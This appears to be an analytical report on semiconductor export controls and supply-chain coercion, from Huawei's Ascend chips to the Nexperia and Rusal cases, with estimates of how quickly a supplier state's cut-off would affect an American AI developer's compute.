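Huawei's AI processors, sold under the name Ascend, now have a large market in China but make up a very small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million processors. Nvidia's processors are also much faster, so the gap in total computing power is wider. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total.

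The unit count is uncertain. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The Ascend 910C and the newer 950 each use two, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 of these processors, about half of Epoch's estimate. However, Epoch's estimate agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

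Memory supply has limited Huawei more than SMIC's manufacturing has. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910C processors. Samsung sent 7 million of those stacks in December 2024, after the US government announced its memory controls but before it required full compliance.

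They expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch later put the figure at 240,000, though for a different Ascend model, so this part of the forecast has held up well. Huawei reached a much higher total, 1.5 million units, by designing around the shortage. Half of them are a version that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles only the part of running a model that needs the least memory bandwidth. Most of the rest use leftover or smuggled foreign memory stacks.

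The shortage has also raised prices. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its 950DT accelerator card, up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times more computing per dollar than the 950DT. At $37,000, the ratio would be about 6.3 if Nvidia's price stayed the same.

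Chinese customers buy these chips partly because they have little choice. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company's share there has dropped to zero. Huawei plans to release its next processor, the Ascend 960, in 2027, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that the best American chips will be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by then, up from five times.

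Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. This is about the closest available evidence of how inferior chips affect an AI developer, and it suggests they cause delay more than collapse.

### TSMC-made chips in Huawei's processors

Huawei used dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. It matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. After reports of an American investigation that October, TSMC promised "prompt action to ensure compliance", according to Fortune (2024). It then suspended shipments to Sophgo, which the US government blacklisted in January 2025.

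In October 2024, SemiAnalysis described thousands of wafers and called the volume relatively low. A year later, it put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million two-die processors, and concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without this stock. In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies in the newer 910C as well, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

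TSMC argued in its defence that a foundry cannot tell who originally developed a design or who will use the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts this in general but argues that the Sophgo order should still have made TSMC suspicious, because the customer was little known and the chip's tens of billions of transistors made it very expensive to develop. TSMC has since become more cautious and dropped another client, PowerAIR of Singapore, after an internal investigation.

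Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, Claims Journal, 2025). Penalties in other Huawei cases were smaller than the sales involved. The American hard drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over shipments worth more than $1.1 billion. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026). A supplier that expects a fine smaller than its sales, and only if it is caught, has little reason to question a profitable order.

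Since early 2025, American rules have also required foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI processor, unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways they can do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had also been using advanced chips through the cloud, and the same rule partly blocked this by requiring licences for such chips in data centres that provide these companies with "significant" computing power.

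Taiwan could put the same burden of proof on TSMC to stop an American developer from ordering chips under another name. The presumption would block disguised designs, but it wouldn't stop the developer from simply buying Nvidia processors from someone who already had them.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List traditionally applied only to the companies named on it. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American technology until BIS listed it too. BIS added another 46 Huawei affiliates in August 2019 and 38 more a year later, but a company can register new subsidiaries much faster than a government can investigate them.

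Patel and colleagues used satellite pictures to find the gap. In Shenzhen, Pengjin was building a chip plant across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the list. They say Huawei controls both companies. Pengjin was not listed, so it could import nearly all of the equipment denied to PXW. At SMIC, an overhead track carried wafers between a listed building and an unlisted one. American officials had to rely on the owners' assurance that the two buildings were not sharing machines.

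On 30 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to close the gap by automatically extending the controls to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce.

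The gap is open again for now, and China helped to reopen it. Even if the rule were in force, it would miss firms that Huawei controls but owns less than half of. A supplier state that listed an American AI developer would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the developer could set up a purchasing company with outside investors.

### What the bans cost suppliers

The most careful study of the cost to exporters is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere. It used records of supply relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls, and compared them with similar unaffected suppliers. In the weeks after an announcement, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what overall market movements would predict,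 an average loss of $857 million in market value per company.

The loss across all the affected suppliers came to $130 billion. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a later version of the study, also reports lower profits, employment and bank lending. The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries.

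The $130 billion covers controls on many Chinese companies, not just the Huawei ban. This fall in market value reflects investors' fears about future controls as well as lost orders. Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, give a more positive account of American makers of chip manufacturing equipment. In the two years after the controls of October 2022, these companies had some of their best results ever. Lam Research lost what may have been its largest customer to the controls and recovered within a year. Part of the boom came from Chinese buyers stocking up before the next round of controls.

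TSMC's experience is more relevant to a threat against an AI developer. Huawei provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, yet TSMC's total revenue rose in both 2020 and 2021 because other customers wanted the capacity. The exporters in the New York Fed study did not have other buyers waiting.

### Damage without a concession

American officials gave ZTE a written list of conditions for ending its ban, but they never gave Huawei one. At various times they linked the Huawei measures to Iran, spying, trade talks and China's military use of technology. Huawei therefore never knew what it had to do to end them. In the model, that puts r about as high as p, so Huawei had little to gain by complying.

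Huawei's survival is therefore weak evidence that a large company can resist coercion. The United States wanted above all to hold Huawei back, and by that measure the controls partly worked. They nearly destroyed its smartphone business for two years and still keep its AI chips far behind Nvidia's. They also gave the Chinese government a strong reason to build an industry that the United States could not cut off.

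A supplier state's threat against an American AI developer would differ from the Huawei case in several ways, only some of which would favour the developer.

The United States had more to withhold than any other supplier state. It could deny Huawei American processors, design software and Google's phone services, and then use its position in chipmaking equipment to reach foundries abroad. But Huawei's phone sales collapsed only after TSMC stopped making its chips, which Taiwan could have ordered on its own. Taiwan would find it much harder to close the other supply routes, which the United States had trouble closing even with its far wider powers.

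Other governments helped the United States, but they acted months or years after it did. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan eventually put Huawei on its own list. A supplier state acting against an American company might have no partners and face opposition from the United States.

The Chinese government also paid for substitutes and gave them a market. The US government could afford similar support, and an American developer would not need a new foundry, because it could rent or buy chips that other companies already had. If it lost access to those chips too, it would be in a worse position than Huawei was. Huawei took almost three years to put a new advanced processor in a phone, but in the meantime it had income from other businesses and a home market that American controls had largely closed to Nvidia. An AI developer sells little besides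 its models, and its customers could switch within days to rivals that still had the best chips.

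## Cut-offs by other governments and a sanction that was withdrawn

The United States could restrict what foreign factories supplied to Huawei because so many of them use American technology. Other governments have less reach and mostly depend on firms in their own territory. China, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands have each tried a similar cut-off since 2019. This section also covers the American sanctions on Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, because the US government withdrew them once it saw that they were also hurting others.

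### Skydio's batteries

Skydio, based in California, is the largest American drone maker. In October 2024, China sanctioned it over sales to Taiwan, along with two other American firms and ten executives, according to Kyiv Post. The measures froze the companies' assets in China and barred Chinese firms from certain transactions with them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Drone-maker Searching for Alternate Battery Suppliers After Chinese Sanctions* (2024). The penalty looked modest because Skydio made its drones in the United States and had already moved most of its purchasing out of China.

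Skydio bought all its batteries from Dongguan Poweramp, a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK. Chinese authorities ordered Poweramp to cut all ties with Skydio, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by DroneXL. Poweramp's Japanese ownership did not protect Skydio's supply, because the factory was in China.

Within three weeks of the sanctions, *China's Sanctions on Skydio* announced that each drone would come with only one battery. Skydio had a substantial stock and was already developing other suppliers, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, did not expect them to deliver until spring 2025, about six months after the sanctions. Because that was a forecast, six months is only a rough estimate of how long replacement took. Rationing made the stock last longer. If a kit normally held three batteries, for example, the same stock would equip three times as many drones. Skydio was still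 in business two years later and reports more than 10,000 flights in support of public safety at the 2026 football World Cup.

Skydio did not publicly change its conduct towards Taiwan, where its only customer was the National Fire Agency. Bry wrote that the company was "undeterred" and proud to support Taiwan. Chang and Wu reported in DIGITIMES that it had affirmed its commitment to Taiwan while looking for batteries across Asia. Skydio asked senior American officials and Taiwan's vice-president for help.

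The fire agency was probably a small customer, but Skydio had good reason to refuse, because a drone maker that dropped Taiwan at China's request would have had trouble selling to the US military. China also published no terms for lifting the sanctions, so Skydio could not count on compliance to restore its battery supply. China may not have wanted a concession. A US official quoted in Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war* suspected that China had targeted Skydio because it competes with DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market.

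The measure did China little harm. Poweramp lost one customer, and American officials gained an argument for buying components elsewhere. Some of the harm fell on Skydio's customers, including Ukraine. CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power* describes the rationing as a limit on the supply of American drones to Ukraine. But no other drone maker lost its batteries, so the cut-off was about as precise as one can be. China got no visible concession, even though conditions were about as favorable as a supplier state could hope for.

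### Japan's licences for chip materials

Japan's dispute with South Korea, which involved photoresist, began over wartime labour. In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered two Japanese companies, Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims.

On 4 July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for shipments of three materials to South Korea: photoresist for EUV machines, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning silicon, and fluorinated polyimide for displays. In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Japanese officials denied any link to the court rulings and cited weaknesses in South Korean export controls, but few South Koreans believed them. Because Japan denied the link, it had no official demand about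 the rulings that the South Korean government could meet.

South Korea looked very exposed. In the first five months of 2019, it bought about 92 percent of its imported photoresist and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan. Its chipmakers had perhaps one to three months of stock. Samsung's leader, Lee Jae-yong, flew to Tokyo within days. In August, Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero.

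Even so, neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to stop production, because their stocks covered the gap in supply. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August, about five weeks after it began requiring licences, and a first shipment of hydrogen fluoride at the end of the month. Japan never imposed a complete and lasting cut-off, so the case provides little evidence of what one would have done.

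South Korean companies looked for substitutes anyway, with government money, and their success depended on whether non-Japanese companies could make the material. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company, expanded its production of very pure hydrogen fluoride, and Japan's share of Korean imports of the chemical fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2022. For photoresist, the share fell only from about 93 to 77 percent, and part of the replacement photoresist came from a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR, a Japanese company.

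The harm to Japan extended beyond chemicals. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars, and their government complained to the World Trade Organization. The government also nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, which alarmed the United States, an ally of both countries.

The dispute ended in March 2023. President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had taken office the year before, announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the victims, with donations from South Korean companies. Japan lifted the licence requirements on the three materials that month and restored South Korea's trusted status in July. Japan got much of what it had wanted on compensation, but almost four years after imposing the requirements, and from a president who had his own reasons for wanting better relations. The requirements probably helped only because Japan could offer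 to remove them.

### Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has used chip exports as a political threat at least once, against South Africa. South Africa had no formal diplomatic ties with Taiwan but allowed it a representative office in Pretoria, the capital. In 2024 it told Taiwan to move the office to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it downgraded the office's status. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure.

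On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 kinds of product, including chips and memory, to South Africa. The rule was to take effect about two months later, but Taiwan suspended it two days after the announcement because South Africa had asked for talks. The rule had not stopped any shipments. South African officials had pointed out that their country supplies the chip industry with platinum-group metals, such as palladium.

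The two-month delay before the rule took effect made sense for a threat, because it gave South Africa time to respond before anyone lost money. But Taiwan had obtained only the talks when it suspended the rule. It may have stopped so soon because the threat had worked, or because it disliked the attention. The threat was also weaker than it sounded, because South Africa has little electronics manufacturing and most of its chips arrive inside finished products from elsewhere.

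The episode shows that Taiwanese officials will consider restricting chips over their own grievance, without an American request. The country they targeted buys few chips and does not protect Taiwan, so threatening an American developer would be a far bigger step.

### Nexperia and the Chinese export block

The Dutch government recently acted against a single chip company whose owner was backed by a powerful government. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes about 110 billion simple chips a year and supplies around 40 percent of the European car industry's needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025). Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. Nexperia made its wafers mainly in Germany and Britain and sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut, packaged and tested the chips.

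On 30 September 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch government had used since 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European company. Karremans justified the order by saying that Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive, had been moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign entity he controlled. In the *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, Karremans rejected reports that the state had seized the company. He described the state's role as supervision and stressed that normal production and exports could and should continue.

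The next day, several Nexperia directors asked a specialised Dutch court, the Enterprise Chamber, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. But *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents that record Dutch officials telling Nexperia that removing its chief executive might win it an exemption from the new American 50 percent rule.

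China retaliated on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The Dutch government (2025) described this measure as company-specific, as its own order had been. The greatest damage, however, fell on carmakers that had no part in the dispute. On 10 October, Nexperia warned carmakers that it could no longer guarantee deliveries, as Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reported. Honda's plant in Mexico stopped making vehicles on 28 October, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*.

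Honda's finance chief put the loss in North America at 110,000 vehicles, WardsAuto reported. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be $3.3 billion in sales, more than Nexperia's 2024 revenue of about $2.1 billion. Nissan also cut production, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at its factories, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The chips cost fractions of a penny, but testing and approving replacements could take up to a year. Toyota had required its suppliers to hold several months of stock since the 2011 earthquake and was better prepared.

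A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 30 October eased the dispute. The United States agreed to suspend the 50 percent rule, and China began to let Nexperia's chips leave the country. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it as a gesture of goodwill, though Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of equipment or knowledge. The Dutch government later told parliament that it had considered possible scenarios and their likelihood before it acted. Officials either foresaw the export block and accepted the serious harm it would cause, or badly misjudged how China would respond.

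China's pressure only partly worked. The minister could suspend his own order, but he had no power over the court, and Wingtech did not get its company back. AP reported that in February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. A state can cut off the right input and still fail if the party under pressure cannot deliver what the state wants. A supplier state could fail in the same way if it threatened an AI company to obtain something only the US government could grant.

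More than a year after the Dutch order, Nexperia is effectively two businesses. The split cut the Chinese business off from European wafers and the European business off from the Dongguan plant, which had handled about 70 percent of shipments. The Chinese business turned to local wafer makers, and its head expects its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), published by Chinese state media, reported mass production on larger wafers within 11 months of the cut-off. Both accounts rely on the Chinese business's executives, who have an interest in sounding confident.

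The European business has also begun to recover. Figures in Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia is op goede weg met herstel, zegt interim-topman* (2026) imply revenue of about $300 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly 40 percent below the company's quarterly average in 2024, though the comparison is rough because the 2024 figure covers the whole group. Revenue rose to $389 million by the third quarter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026). Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, credits some of the demand to customers who want chips that do not depend on China, and thinks the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

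The owners and managers are still in dispute. In July 2026, the two governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). By November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, with fines of up to €300 million (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China. Its shares have lost more than 70 percent of their value this year (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

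Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations quoted in the Reuters report, said that the Dutch "only took over an office building". China controlled the plant and had told Nexperia's Chinese staff to ignore orders from the Netherlands. Taiwan would have the same difficulty controlling TSMC's plant in Arizona.

### How Rusal's customers protected it

On 6 April 2018, the US Treasury Department sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, and companies he controlled, including Rusal. Rusal made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium and was the largest producer outside China. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Rusal and exposed foreigners to penalties if they carried out significant transactions on its behalf. The United States had enormous power over banks and traders everywhere, and Rusal had little hope of replacing them.

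Rusal's shares in Hong Kong fell by about half on the next trading day. Traders stopped buying its metal, and the London Metal Exchange restricted new deliveries of it. The price of aluminium also rose from about $2,000 a tonne to a peak above $2,700 in less than two weeks, so factories that had never bought from Rusal had to pay more.

Producers outside China other than Rusal made about 24 million tonnes of aluminium a year. If the price had stayed $500 a tonne higher for a year, their customers would have paid roughly $12 billion more, which exceeds Rusal's annual revenue of about $10 billion. Long-term contracts would have delayed some of that increase. European governments also worried about the supply of alumina, the powder from which smelters make aluminium, because Rusal owned a refinery in Ireland that was Europe's largest source of it.

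On 23 April, 17 days after imposing the sanctions, the Treasury Department extended the deadline for companies to end their dealings with Rusal to October and announced that it could lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. The aluminium price fell sharply the same day. The department extended the deadline several more times while the two sides negotiated.

The United States lifted the sanctions on Rusal in January 2019. In return, Deripaska cut his stake in En+, Rusal's parent company, from about 70 percent to below 45 percent, and En+ agreed to have a majority of independent directors on its board and to report regularly to the Treasury Department. Deripaska remained under sanctions. Many members of Congress thought the terms were too soft, and a Senate attempt to block the deal fell three votes short. Rusal sold about 7 percent less aluminium in 2018 than in 2017, but its revenue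 rose slightly, partly because the sanctions had raised the price of aluminium.

Others depended on Rusal so much that the original sanctions were too damaging to maintain, but the company still had to make concessions. The Treasury Department had named a demand that Deripaska and En+ could meet, and it kept the sanctions in place, with repeated reprieves, until they met it. The reprieves reduced the harm to customers, but they must also have reduced the pressure on Deripaska.

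An AI developer's customers could replace it more easily than Rusal's customers could replace Rusal, so its protection would come instead from its investors and the companies expecting its money, such as its cloud providers, which would have the most to lose. Most of these companies are American, and a Dutch or Taiwanese minister could ignore their complaints more easily than the Treasury Department could ignore American manufacturers and allied governments. South Korea would find the complaints harder to ignore, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory contracts that depend on the growth of American AI.

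### How the outcomes compare

The table separates the Dutch order on Nexperia from China's response, since the two governments wanted different things.

| Case | Demand | Instrument | First harm | Cost to the sender | Response and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China against Skydio, 2024 | None published; the complaint was sales to Taiwan | Sanctions and an order to the sole battery supplier | Rationing within three weeks | Very small | Skydio sought new suppliers and publicly stood by Taiwan |
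| Japan against South Korea, 2019–2023 | None official; apparently about wartime compensation | Licences for three materials | Delays within weeks, but no halt in chip production | Lost chemical sales, a boycott, damaged relations | South Korea found substitutes; settlement under a new president |
| Taiwan against South Africa, 2025 | Restore the status of its office | Planned licences for 47 products | None | Negligible | South Africa asked for talks; Taiwan suspended the plan in two days |
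| Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 | Keep production and knowledge in Europe | Power to block company decisions | None intended | Chip shortages after Chinese retaliation | Minister suspended the order after 50 days; court measures continue |
| China's response over Nexperia, 2025 | Reverse the Dutch intervention | Export licences for one company's Chinese plants | Delivery warning in 6 days, a car plant halted in 24 | Lost exports and a lasting push to find other suppliers | Order suspended, but Wingtech did not regain control |
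| United States against Rusal, 2018–2019 | Deripaska must give up control | Financial sanctions, including threats to third parties | Next trading day | Higher aluminium prices for American firms and allies | Control given up; sanctions lifted after nearly ten months |

The targets that made real concessions faced demands they could understand and at least partly meet. Deripaska could sell shares, Karremans could suspend an order, and ZTE had written terms. Skydio and South Korea had no such terms and held out, although South Korea's government later settled. This fits the argument that reassurance matters as much as the threat, but the governments that published clear terms also had the most power, so either the reassurance or the power could explain the concessions.

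How narrowly a measure hit its target seems to have mattered less than one might expect. China's measure against Skydio hurt almost no one else and gained nothing visible, while its measure against Nexperia hurt carmakers on three continents and got a government to change its position within weeks. Harm to bystanders can therefore add to the pressure when they can lobby the party that has to decide. In the Rusal case, the bystanders lobbied the sender, so the harm put pressure on the sender instead. A shortage of AI chips in the United States would give American companies reason to lobby both their own government and the supplier state, and it is hard to know which would give way first.

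There are too few cases to estimate a reliable success rate. If China's response over Nexperia and the Rusal sanctions count as successes, and the Dutch order is left out because it withheld nothing, two of five attempts worked. Even if these five were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 85 percent. The sample also leaves out any threats that worked in private.

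The smaller senders' behaviour may be more informative. Taiwan suspended its plan as soon as South Africa offered to talk, and the Netherlands suspended its order once the United States and China had reached a deal. Japan kept its restrictions for years but approved enough shipments to keep South Korean factories running. None of the three has yet imposed a complete and lasting chip cut-off on its own initiative against a target that could retaliate strongly. An American AI company with its government's support would be such a target.

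## How soon a cut-off would hurt

ZTE stopped its main operations within a month of losing access to American parts, because it needed them for every phone and router it sold. An AI developer sells the output of chips that are already in data centres, so after a cut-off it could still use those chips to train models and serve customers.

A cut-off stops new compute from arriving but leaves a company the compute it already uses, so the company loses no capacity at first and then gradually falls behind its plans and its rivals. Its finances could suffer much sooner. Rusal's shares lost half their value on the first trading day after the American sanctions, and an AI developer's investors would also react long before any chips failed to arrive. Anthropic has planned data-centre rents averaging about $25 billion a year, and it might owe much of that even if it had no chips to put in the buildings.

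### How long each input takes to run out

JP Morgan estimates that TSMC needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI processor. Suppose that building, shipping and installing the servers takes two more months. If TSMC refused one company's new orders but finished the wafers it had already started, the last chips would reach the company's data centres about five months later. If TSMC also held back finished chips, deliveries would stop after about two months. The US government let foundries finish Huawei's orders in 2020.

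Manufacturers attach high-bandwidth memory to the processor during packaging, so a memory cut-off would take about three months to affect the data centre, plus however long existing stocks lasted. A buyer that expects trouble can stockpile enough to last a long time, as Huawei did with foreign memory, but an American developer would find that hard now that Samsung has sold out for 2027.

A foundry needs fresh photoresist for every layer it prints, so work would stop even on half-finished wafers when the supply ran out. With one to three months of stock, as South Korean chipmakers had in 2019, a foundry could keep data centres supplied for about four to six months after a Japanese ban. It could not stockpile enough for a much longer dispute, because photoresist generally keeps for only months.

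Losing access to new lithography machines would take the longest to hurt. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine and that ASML has almost filled its order book for 2027. Until recently, ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test each machine, and it is trying to cut that to 15 or 16. A Dutch export ban would also stop machines that were about to leave the factory. If installing one at a foundry takes six months, the chip shortfall would reach data centres about 11 months after the ban.

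Even then the loss would be small at first. Customers were running 314 EUV machines in mid-2026, and TNW puts ASML's planned production at about 65 standard EUV machines for the year, with 30 percent more capacity in 2027. If the number in use would otherwise grow by 65 in the first year and 85 in the second, a complete ban would leave chipmakers with 83 percent of the machines they expected after one year and 68 percent after two.

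### Running EUV machines without ASML

The Dutch government could get faster results by stopping spare parts and service. ASML employs about 10,000 people in customer support and keeps spare parts near its customers' plants, which lets it meet more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours. ASML says a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute.

EUV machines needed particularly heavy maintenance when they first went into mass production. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported in 2019 that the machines were available about 75 percent of the time on average, or 85 percent for customers that put off ASML's updates. A newer model had just cut the time needed to replace a defective mirror from 48 hours to between 8 and 10. Current machines are presumably more reliable, but they still need parts that wear out and that only ASML can supply.

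There is no published figure for how long an EUV machine would run without servicing by ASML's engineers. The closest evidence comes from a debate about older machines in China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese chip plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* mentions experts who think all the affected machines would stop working within a year.

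ChinaTalk itself expects a slower decline. ASML mostly hires its service engineers in China locally, and Chinese chipmakers could offer them higher pay to stay. Parts would be a bigger problem. Unauthorised vendors already sell some, though, and a Beijing company might be able to supply replacement lasers. TrendForce says chipmakers could stock up on spares, but doubts that outside firms could fully replace the original suppliers' precision components and software.

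TSMC would have some of the same options. ASML runs a training centre in Taiwan where customers' engineers learn to maintain its machines, and TSMC could strip some machines for parts to keep others going. But EUV machines are harder to maintain than DUV machines, and The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that ASML's own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' plants. A reasonable guess is that output would start to fall within months and that the loss would be severe within a year or so.

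ASML also monitors its EUV machines remotely through continuous contact that lets it detect interruptions and unusual activity, according to an internal company presentation reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Tom's Hardware. ASML prepared the presentation after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested in mid-2026 that an EUV machine might have reached China. The company says it knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made, including 26 retired ones, and that none is in China. This monitoring would help the Dutch government stop a foundry from moving a machine or passing it on, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it reveals whose chips a machine is printing.

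ASML may also be able to switch the machines off remotely. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* cited people familiar with the matter who said the two companies could do this if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could, and according to TNW (2024), it would probably do so through the software updates that maintenance requires. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the Bangkok Post.

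A remote shutdown of ASML's EUV machines would stop production at once, but chips already past the EUV stage would keep reaching data centres for about three months. The shutdown would be far out of proportion to a dispute with one AI company, because it would also stop chips for every other customer. The Dutch export rules cover goods and software that leave the country, so they would not obviously let a minister order ASML to disable a machine already in Taiwan. A shutdown would also show every chipmaker that its most expensive equipment could be stopped over a dispute it had no part in.

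The following estimates rest on the assumptions above about packaging, servers and installation:

| Measure | When the shortage would reach data centres | Who would lose chips |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC withholds the company's finished chips | About 2 months | Mainly the target company |
| Memory makers refuse to supply its custom chips | About 3 months, plus stocks | Mainly the target company |
| ASML disables EUV machines | About 3 months | All the foundry's advanced customers |
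| TSMC refuses the company's new orders | About 5 months | Mainly the target company |
| Japan stops photoresist exports | About 4–6 months | All the foundry's customers |
| ASML withdraws parts and engineers | Within months, becoming severe after a year or so | All the foundry's advanced customers |
| The Netherlands stops new EUV machines | About 11 months, and small at first | All buyers of advanced chips |

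For a custom chip, the measures that target a single company most selectively are also among the fastest to work. The Dutch government controls the strongest monopoly in the supply chain, but its measures would take the longest to work unless it used the remote shutdown.

### Falling behind with a fixed stock of chips

Once deliveries stop, the damage depends on how fast everyone else is growing. Suppose the target company's compute stays fixed while its rivals' grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the share that the target has of what it would have had by keeping pace is

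$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{g^{t}}$$

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives two growth rates that could be used for *g*, one for the flow of new computing power and one for the total stock. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When a flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, and Epoch's November estimate for total compute capacity was almost the same, at 2.6-fold over a year.

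Epoch's other November figure, 4.6-fold, is for the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. That capacity depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw computing power, so the slower rate is the better guide to how much computation a company could put into training.

| Time since deliveries stopped | Share at 2.5-fold growth | Share at 4.6-fold growth |
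|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 68% |
| 6 months | 63% | 47% |
| 1 year | 40% | 22% |
| 2 years | 16% | 5% |

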